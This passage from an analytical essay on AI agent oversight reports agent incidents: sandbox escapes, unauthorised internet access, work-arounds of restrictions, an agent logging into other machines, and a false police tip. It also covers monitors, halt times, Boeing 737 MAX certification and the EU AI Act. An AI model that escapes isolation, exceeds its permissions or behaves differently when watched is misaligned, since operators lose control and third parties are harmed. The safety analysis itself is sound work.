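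OpenAI already used monitors that examine a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that customers get with ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testers often reasonably remove such protections to find out what a model can do, but the isolation then has to hold without them.

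### An alert without a stop

After the breach, OpenAI adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure should therefore pause the activity, whereas Knight Capital's staff looked for the cause while the system kept trading.

On 20 September another agent got out of a training sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged the alert three minutes later, according to OpenAI's own account (reported in Stan 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert counted as one of the most severe, they missed the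 30-minute limit by about two hours.

Salem's operators, whose automatic stop had also failed, needed only 25 seconds to shut down the reactor manually. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and abandoned the model involved.

### Anthropic's agents on live websites

Anthropic's models also reached real systems during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). As with Knight's $2 million cap, people assumed a limit was in place, but nothing enforced it.

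Anthropic later reran one case after editing the record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The company judged the behaviour narrow because the models kept to their assigned exercises, did not hide their actions, and sometimes tried to stop the task. That is reassuring about the models' aims, but it also means that an agent can break into a real system while doing its assigned job.

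In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers milder incidents in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

In one of those actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, and the city's police called the delay "unacceptable", as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October 2026.

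No spending or rate limit would have stopped the tip, because it was a single message that cost nothing to send. A permission to read public websites but not submit forms would have stopped it, if the harness could reliably distinguish reading from submitting. This can be hard because some websites accept information through the same kind of request that fetches a page.

### Offline training and a 35-second halt

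Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI did the same for the training of its most capable models (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 23 October 2026). A company can check compliance with a ban on all live access more easily than with a list of permitted sites, and the ban leaves fewer connections that could contain a flaw. But the ban makes evaluations and training somewhat less realistic, because agents in ordinary use work on the live internet.

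OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. It is good that OpenAI found these holes itself, but it had just strengthened the system, so one round of testing cannot show that the system is secure. OpenAI had said in August that it was automating such tests to run continuously, which seems necessary because each new model may find paths that the previous one missed.

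OpenAI now ends the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The company has also built a central system to track the models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

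The 35 seconds begin when someone, or some program, decides to stop the model. The table applies them to the September incident.

| How the run ends | Time since the first successful question |
|---|---|
| Automatic halt at the alert | Under 13 minutes |
| Staff order a halt when they acknowledge the alert | Under 16 minutes |
| Staff use the full 30 minutes | About 43 minutes |
| What happened | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

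A working halt would have saved about two hours even if staff had used all the time they were allowed. Making the halt faster would save almost no more time, because most of the remaining delay comes from noticing and deciding. A regulator that wanted to make the 35 seconds a legal requirement would have to specify when the 35 seconds begin. It would also have to consider the agents that customers use, since this system covers only research computers.

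Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a separate program that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The time to halt is therefore effectively zero for actions the classifier recognises. However, it can miss some actions, as can any safeguard that depends on interpreting what an action means.

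### Harm made of permitted steps

The main objection to envelopes is that an agent can do harm through steps that are each allowed. Anthropic's vending agent had permission to set prices and used it to sell below cost. An agent with access to customer records and email can send the records to a stranger, though neither permission looks alarming by itself. A gateway that checks one action at a time would approve both reading the records and sending the email.

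The difficulty grows with the length of the task and the number of agents. Reed and colleagues also warn that training may reward agents for finding ways around monitoring. In July, OpenAI's agents divided the work among themselves, so a check on one agent would have shown only part of the plan.

Defenders of envelopes can reply that narrow permissions still limit the loss, even when nobody recognises the harmful pattern. An agent that can open only the record of the customer it is serving can leak one record instead of 100,000. Narrow permissions also leave fewer combinations to check. Cutting an agent's permissions from 20 to five reduces the possible pairs from 190 to ten, which an engineer can review in an afternoon.

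This reply is convincing for money, files and other things a computer can count. It is weaker where a single act does the damage, as with a false police report or a leaked password. The only reliable limit in such cases is to withhold the permission altogether, and that can remove the reason for having the agent. For example, a purchasing agent without web access cannot compare prices outside its approved list.

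The Hugging Face breach was different because the agents broke through their limits instead of misusing their permissions. Narrower permissions would have helped there too, but by leaving fewer openings. The agents got out through the exception for installing software, which had been a reasonable convenience.

Companies can also monitor whole sequences of actions. OpenAI tested a newer monitoring system for long-running agents by replaying a small set of internal cases in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. In one of the missed cases, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and, without a good reason, began logging in to other machines assigned to the same employee. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. The result is promising,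 but the cases were failures OpenAI already knew about, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system would catch harmful sequences that nobody has yet recognised.

Zhu and Cai suggest that developers should widen an agent's powers only when they have evidence that its authority is bounded, that someone would detect a failure, and that recovery is safe. They offer this as a rule of thumb, not a certified measure. A regulator could make it more exact by requiring the deployer to state the most that an agent could spend, delete or disclose before anyone noticed, and to identify the limit that enforces each figure. The purchasing agent could spend up to $5,000 a day for at most seven days, or $35,000 in total. A deployer that could not give a figure for its agent's emails would have good reason to require approval before the agent sends them.

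## Certification that assumed a fast pilot: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers must assess how much damage a fault could do before the pilots correct it, and regulators must accept the assessment before the aircraft carries passengers. For the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and respond within about four seconds. Real crews took longer or responded differently. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

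### What MCAS did

The MAX is the latest version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its engines are larger than its predecessor's, and Boeing's tests showed that they tended to lift the nose further when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS was added so that the MAX would meet handling standards and fly enough like the previous model for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

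MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The MAX has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. It moved the stabiliser when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the sensor's reading passed a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a trim switch on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly.

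Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft's approval, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds because test pilots had found poor handling near a stall. The stabiliser could move only 4.2 degrees nose-down, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to its limit.

The higher limit also made the pilot's reaction time matter more. According to KNKT, MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate it reached the original limit in just over two seconds, so a pilot who reacted after four seconds and one who reacted after ten would have found the stabiliser in the same position. Under the new limit, it would have moved 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten.

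### How the failure got a tolerable rating

Certification grades each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a worse grade brings stricter design requirements. Boeing reached its grade for a false MCAS activation as follows:

1. In late 2012, its engineers listed ways MCAS could fail, including moving the stabiliser to its limit when it should not.
2. They reproduced that movement in a flight simulator by commanding the stabiliser directly. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but they received none of the other warnings that a faulty sensor would cause.
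3. The engineers assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and promptly use the trim switch to relieve the force on the control column.
4. On that basis, Boeing rated the failure "major" in normal flight, meaning that it could increase the crew's workload or reduce their control.
5. A "major" rating did not require a fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations of events that could cause a failure, and it allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

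The rating determined what hardware was required. A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million, which generally means comparing two sensors. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the first crash. With two sensors on each aircraft, that gave one failure in a million sensor hours, which is within the limit for a major failure but ten times the limit for a hazardous one. A single failure is weak evidence for a rate, however, and Boeing's longer record for the 737 suggests something nearer one in 10 million. That record shows 25 stall-warning activations in 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty sensors.

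Boeing kept the rating when it raised the limit in 2016. It told investigators that pilots had tried the larger movement at low speed in the simulator and rated it only minor, and that high-speed flight remained the critical case. KNKT concluded from its own analysis that the simulator tests never included the full 2.5 degrees. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but neither describes a test of repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct each movement before the next.

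### Where the four seconds came from

Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allows about one second to recognise a fault and three more to begin correcting it. In the passage KNKT cites, these are the minimum times a test pilot should wait before starting to recover from an autopilot fault, so that the test does not depend on unusually quick reflexes. That is sensible as a minimum, but a pilot who expects a fault and deliberately waits three seconds does not show how long a surprised pilot will take.

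A review by several countries' aviation authorities found no studies supporting the pilot response times the FAA assumed, and that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer to respond. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites that review and adds evidence from Boeing's files.

In a simulator session in 2012, two Boeing test pilots had to stop a stabiliser that kept moving. One recovered in about four seconds with help from the other crew member. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and found the result "catastrophic". On 1 November an engineer asked colleagues whether Boeing should raise the hazard rating to catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

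The session was harsher than one false activation of the original MCAS design, because the pilots were in a steadily tightening turn and the stabiliser could move further than MCAS then allowed. It was closer to a false activation of the 2016 version. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser moves 2.7 degrees in ten seconds, slightly more than the 2016 limit, although a given movement has less effect at low speed.

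Two pilots are too few to estimate an average, but one slow pilot is enough to show that a response within four seconds is not certain. A rough calculation shows how reliable the pilots needed to be. Regulators generally accept a catastrophic failure only if it should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If a slow response to a faulty sensor would destroy the aircraft, the share of crews who could be slow is

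> one in a billion ÷ one in a million = one in 1,000

At the lower failure rate from the older aircraft, no more than one crew in 100 could respond incorrectly. The design therefore needed between 99% and 99.9% of crews to respond correctly, and Boeing's assessment contained no evidence that they would.

### Who knew

From 2015 to 2018, Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents on MCAS. At least four of the employees who prepared, reviewed or received them were authorised representatives, who check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets the rules. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the result. Boeing found no record of having shared the documents with the FAA, and no rule required it to do so.

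The programme's general manager and its chief project engineer said they had not known of the result either. The chief project engineer had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on advice from the engineers, none of whom reported directly to him.

Delegation appeals to regulators because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. Boeing's engineers did ask the right questions about MCAS. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and the same engineer raised concerns about faulty readings after a test flight in June 2016. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem, a colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Attendees at a meeting that month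 decided against a redesign, and the representative's concerns did not reach the FAA.

Boeing also had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA demanded simulator training. The discount could have cost Boeing $200 million on the firm orders alone. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Hours after senior managers approved the redesign of MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove it from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

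Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the wider role of MCAS and updated one description of the system. But it did not update the safety assessment of the stabiliser, so KNKT thought the FAA's flight-control specialists might not have known about the new limit.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions about motives therefore deserve some caution, but the ten-second result comes from Boeing's own documents. A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no "noncompliances". In the FAA's view, then, a dangerous design had passed certification even though no one had broken the rules.

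### What the crews faced

The day before the first crash, a mechanic fitted the Lion Air aircraft with a replacement left-side sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, Lion Air 043, the captain's control column began to shake as a stall warning, and alerts indicated that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then started pushing the nose down. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. They used the cutout switches and landed safely. The captain did not mention the switches in his maintenance report, so the next crew did not know they had been used.

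On Lion Air 610, the captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. This was faster than Boeing had assumed, but it did not stop the stabiliser. Pulling back normally interrupts an electric nose-down command on the 737, but Boeing had disabled that feature while MCAS was operating. The stabiliser kept moving for ten seconds before the captain used the trim switch. MCAS activated more than 20 times over the next six minutes, and the captain kept control. The first officer then took over, but his trim inputs were too short to undo each movement. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

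The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the first crash, the FAA had ordered a flight manual revision that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, the left sensor's reading rose to 59 degrees above the right one's. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds later. After another activation, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, as the FAA had instructed.

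But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to hold it level. The data suggest that someone had turned the electric trim back on by about 32 seconds before impact. Two brief nose-up corrections followed. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

| Case | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | About 4 seconds to recognise the fault and respond | Assumed recovery |
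| Faster pilot in Boeing's simulator | About 4 seconds | Recovery |
| Slower pilot in Boeing's simulator | More than 10 seconds | "Catastrophic" |
| Lion Air 043 | 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem | Safe landing |
| Lion Air 610 | About 10 seconds to first use of the trim switch | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian 302 | About 12 seconds to first use of the trim switch | 157 deaths |

Part of the problem is that the times measure different things. A pilot can react to the force on the control column within two seconds and still need minutes to find its cause. "Response within three seconds" could mean either reacting to the force or finding its cause, and only a pilot who has found the cause will turn to the cutout switches.

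Some critics put more of the blame on the pilots. The crew of Lion Air 043 showed that recovery was possible, and KNKT identified three ways to do it: stop using the trim switch, hold it long enough to undo each movement, or cut the power to the stabiliser. But it is odd to expect pilots to stop using the switch when they don't know that using it resets MCAS. The NTSB noted that industry experts generally want designs that limit the consequences of human error. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in an NTSB press release that "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed".

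### The repair

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in the United States in November 2020 with three main changes to MCAS.

The software now compares both sensors and switches MCAS off if their readings differ too much. In 2019, Boeing gave the threshold as 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted. The readings in the accidents differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, which would have kept MCAS from acting. MCAS can also activate only once each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column alone.

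The last change limits what MCAS can do. If both sensors stuck at the same wrong angle, comparing them would not reveal the fault, much as Salem's second breaker did not help when both had jammed. MCAS would then push the nose down only once, by an amount the pilots could counteract, so they would no longer have to diagnose the problem within seconds to keep control. They would still need some skill, and the FAA now requires the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

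Boeing already had a similar design in its refuelling tanker for the US Air Force, which was based on the larger 767. The tanker's MCAS used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power over it. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. As with Citigroup's basket limit in New York, the company had a better safeguard elsewhere.

### The 2020 certification act

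The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate the decision on whether a large airliner complies with the rules until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

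The act also gave the FAA two years to write rules requiring that safety assessments of significant design changes consider "realistic pilot response times". Manufacturers would have to update each assessment after any later change and give the FAA its underlying data and assumptions. These requirements address what went wrong in 2016.

The FAA published a broad revision of its rules on system safety assessments in August 2024, after the deadline, and the revision took effect that September. It requires an aircraft to give pilots information that lets them correct an unsafe condition in time, but it does not specify how many seconds they need. That is reasonable because no single figure could suit every fault. A manufacturer still has to justify the time it assumes.

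The NTSB made seven recommendations in 2019. They included checking similar assumptions about pilot response on all other large US airliners, developing validated ways to test how pilots respond, and building systems that tell pilots which action comes first when several alarms sound. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely a crew was to make an error with a particular design.

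The act barred the FAA from approving large airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. When that deadline threatened to block approval of the last two versions of the MAX, Congress exempted them. In exchange, it required Boeing to add another check on the sensors and a way to silence false stall warnings to the MAX, on a timetable that starts when the MAX 10 is approved.

### Assumptions inside a passed test

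The MAX shows that testing before deployment can fail even when it covers the right fault. Boeing anticipated a false MCAS activation and tried it in a simulator. The failure passed the assessment because Boeing counted the pilot as a safeguard without testing whether pilots would respond as assumed.

The same thing could easily happen with the purchasing agent. Suppose its provider tests the fault described earlier, which costs $10,000 a minute, and assumes an employee will stop the agent within a minute, so it rates the $10,000 loss as minor. If the employee really takes six minutes, the loss is $60,000. If the provider later raises the limit on each purchase from $500 to $2,000, about the same proportional increase as from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, the loss becomes $240,000, but the original test report would still show a pass.

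A regulator could require the provider to calculate the loss a fault would cause if nobody intervened. If that loss is unacceptable, the provider would have to add an automatic limit or run unannounced tests, as under the operator-time rule modelled on nuclear practice. The tests would have to include every alert the fault would cause. The provider would also have to repeat the assessment whenever it gave the agent more power.

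Such tests are expensive, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching. But a regulator can at least ask for the assumed response time and the evidence for it. This is especially useful when providers assess their own systems, since an outside reader may be the first person with no incentive to accept the figure.

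## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets most providers of high-risk AI systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Unlike Boeing, which had to persuade the FAA to accept its assumption about pilots, these providers will not need outside approval before they sell. A provider checks its system against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration that the system meets them, and answers to the authorities later if it doesn't.

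The stop-button duty is one of those requirements. Others cover risk management, accuracy and robustness, so the Act already contains versions of some of the designs that critics propose in place of stop buttons. The protection they give depends largely on how much testing can establish before the system is in use. Testing can establish a lot about software that ranks job applications, but much less about an agent that chooses its own steps.

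The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed parts of the procedure and postponed it. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### One recruitment tool, from classification to monitoring

A company that sells software to read job applications and rank the candidates must first decide whether the software is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Nannini and colleagues place the screening and ranking of applicants under the annex's employment heading, so this software is high-risk.

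Many uses of AI are hard to classify under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues report that experts in a 2023 study could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses, although the Act's text was not yet final. Agents that can do any office task are especially hard to classify. Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that a system also remains high-risk if the person reviewing its output cannot in fact overturn it.

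Once a recruitment tool is classed as high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat this for as long as the system is in use. Discrimination is the obvious risk. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that had learned from past hiring to downgrade CVs mentioning women's activities. A provider can check its own data for the same pattern.

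Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. In a hypothetical test, a provider runs a hiring tool on 1,000 old applications, 200 of which experienced recruiters considered suitable. The tool shortlists 180 of those 200, or 90%. But if the 200 were 100 men and 100 women, and the tool shortlisted 98 of the men and 82 of the women, the overall figure would not show this serious difference. The provider must therefore also disclose how performance varies between relevant groups. Even that would not reveal a bias the recruiters share with the tool, because the test treats their judgements as correct.

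The provider records the design, data, tests and oversight measures in a technical file. It also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for tasks such as design, testing and later changes. For a recruitment tool, the provider carries out the Article 43 assessment itself. It checks that the quality management system meets the Act, that the file shows the tool complies, and that the development process and monitoring plan match the file. The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database.

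After the sale, the provider must collect evidence of how the tool performs and correct any faults. It must report serious incidents, which include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Unlawful discrimination by the tool could therefore count as a serious incident even if nobody is physically hurt. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

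### Who does the assessing

| System | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | The manufacturer or a notified body, depending on the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

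A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Of the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones can require assessment by a notified body. For other regulated products, the amended Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that product law already requires. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside body by following standards. For a product containing high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications "covering all requirements set out in Section 2", which includes Articles 9, 14 and 15.

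The amendment also lists the specialisms for which notified bodies can apply, including a code for emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". However, an agent that screens job applicants will not need a notified body, because hiring falls outside the biometrics category.

Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and it is practical because the provider knows the system best and outside reviewers who understand AI are scarce. National authorities can still inspect the file after the sale, order corrections or remove the system from the market. But, as at Boeing, the firm that makes the assumptions also judges them, and an authority may not read the file until something has gone wrong.

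### Unfinished standards and later dates

Harmonised standards are meant to reduce this discretion. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the system falls short. Providers can comply without following the standards, but they must justify their own methods.

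The standards are late. As of April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, only the quality management standard had completed its public enquiry, in January. The standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity, data quality and bias were still working drafts. The standards bodies had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote, and aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. If the process fails, the Commission can issue its own specifications.

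A finished standard may still leave the provider with the hardest choice, which is how accurate a system must be. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the standard on accuracy sets out metrics and methods but no minimum accuracy for sale. One recruitment tool might find 82% of the suitable women and another 95%, and both providers could cite the same standard. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that the committee's members come largely from industry. Industry engineers know what is feasible, but they also have reasons to avoid a demanding minimum.

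The delay was one reason the European Union postponed the Annex III requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products by a year.

Systems already on sale have longer to comply. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it makes a significant change to the design. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that has no Article 14 stop function, if the first copy was sold in November 2027 and the design has not changed significantly since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Few providers leave software unchanged for long, so many of these exemptions should be short. However, a provider might delay a useful safety improvement that would count as a significant change.

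### Article 14 among the other requirements

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks, in particular "where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) identifies these other requirements as those in Articles 9 to 13 and 15, which run from risk management to cybersecurity. The overseer therefore deals mainly with the risks that remain after the provider has designed, documented and tested the system.

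Three of the four proposed replacements for the stop button have some counterpart in the Act, though each counterpart is weaker than the proposal's supporters would want. This weakens the claim that the Act relies on a stop button where it should rely on better safeguards.

| Proposed replacement | Nearest counterpart in the Act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The provider specifies the intended purpose, including the conditions of use | A duty to block the system from leaving those conditions |
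| Automatic safeguard | Robustness under Article 15 | A duty to install one |
| Testing before deployment | Articles 9, 15 and 43 | A required pass mark and, usually, an outside tester |
| Strict liability | None; a separate directive deals with it | – |

An automatic safeguard comes closest to directly replacing the person who operates the stop button. Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Gardhouse and colleagues take this to mean measures such as a backup system, a block on outputs when the system's confidence is too low, or an automatic shutdown when a known error occurs. These could act faster than a person, but the word "may" makes them optional for providers.

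Article 9 sets a general order for safeguards. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as is technically feasible, then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. But the Act does not specify where a stop button belongs in that order. Suppose a provider's risk analysis shows that a fault could do serious harm within ten seconds, and the provider's only safeguard is a stop button. An authority could reasonably object that Article 9 required a safer design first, if one was feasible, but it would have to rely on general wording, because nothing in Article 14 expressly prevents a provider from counting a stop that comes too late as a safeguard.

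### How machinery law ranks the emergency stop

EU machinery law is clearer. Under the 2023 Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop backs up other safeguards and may not replace them. For example, a metal press needs a guard that keeps hands away from its moving parts, even if it has a stop button for emergencies the guard fails to prevent.

The regulation also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not make the machine stop any faster. This exemption resembles the intervention-time test, applied to each machine individually. Article 14 of the AI Act has no such exemption, only the general qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate".

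The amendment takes AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and instructs the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the relevant ones in the AI Act section containing Article 14. A robot arm with a high-risk AI controller would then probably need human oversight modelled on Article 14. The Machinery Regulation already forbids using an emergency stop as a substitute for a guard.

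Recruitment and credit systems will have only the general order in Article 9. Lawmakers could make it explicit for stop buttons with one more sentence in Article 14, along these lines:

> A provider may not rely on a person's ability to stop the system in place of another measure that could reasonably have prevented the harm.

This illustrative wording would be harder to apply than the rule for presses, because a guard against unfair rankings is harder to recognise than a guard against crushed hands. It would still settle the case of the ten-second fault whenever a limit or automatic cut-off was available.

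### What a checklist can show about an overseer

An assessor also has to decide whether the human oversight works. Langer and colleagues usefully distinguish two ways to find out, in a short position paper that reports no experiment of its own.

An auditor can use a checklist to assess compliance with Article 14, confirming that the system has a stop button, that the overseer has been trained, and that someone has warned the overseer about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. These checks are inexpensive and catch a provider that has done nothing, but an overseer who satisfies every item can still miss every fault.

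An experiment measures whether overseers who watch the system for a set period notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and correct the right decisions. The provider can also compare two screen designs or two ways of explaining a ranking. An experiment could also record how long each intervention takes, a figure that the timing argument depends on and that a checklist cannot provide.

Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites one such experiment, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this does not mean they did worse with the AI than without it. The clinicians were trained professionals, but a tick beside "aware of automation bias" would not have shown how many of their errors it accounted for.

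Experiments need specialists to design them, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. They also need more trials than a provider might expect. Suppose the recruitment company secretly inserts 30 bad rankings and its overseers catch all of them. If they really missed one bad ranking in ten, the chance of this perfect score would be

> 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A perfect score on 30 trials gives reasonable confidence only that overseers miss fewer than about one in ten. Showing with the same confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100 would take about 300 trials without a miss. A large provider could manage that many, but they would be a heavy burden for a small one, especially if it has to repeat the test after updates or staff changes.

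Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. It would be better to choose the method according to the risk. A stop button on a slow system may need only a checklist and a short drill, but a provider that relies on a person to catch a fast or subtle fault should have to show that people catch it. The authorities also need to set the standard in advance. Langer and colleagues warn that without one, a provider can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best available.

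### Why tests fit agents badly

Suppose the recruitment company turns its tool into an agent that searches the web for information about candidates, writes to them, books interviews and sends rejections. The old accuracy test covers only the ranking of candidates.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 15's measures suit well-specified tasks with checkable answers, such as image recognition, but fit agents poorly. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy, and there may be no single correct decision. Consistency does not help, because in practice testers measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time. Robustness is the most relevant measure because it concerns stable behaviour under changing conditions. However, the Act treats it mainly as resistance to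 technical faults, and an agent may pursue its goal in an unintended way without any such fault.

Anthropic's vending machine experiment illustrates the problem. After the losses described earlier, the company repeated it with better models and oversight tools, including a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Good results with one group of users were a poor guide to how the agent would cope with another. Some agents also behave better when they expect to be watched, so even a realistic test may overstate how well they behave.

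Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the most general version of the objection. Developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. A small calculation shows the scale. An agent that chooses among 20 actions at each of ten steps has

> 20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion

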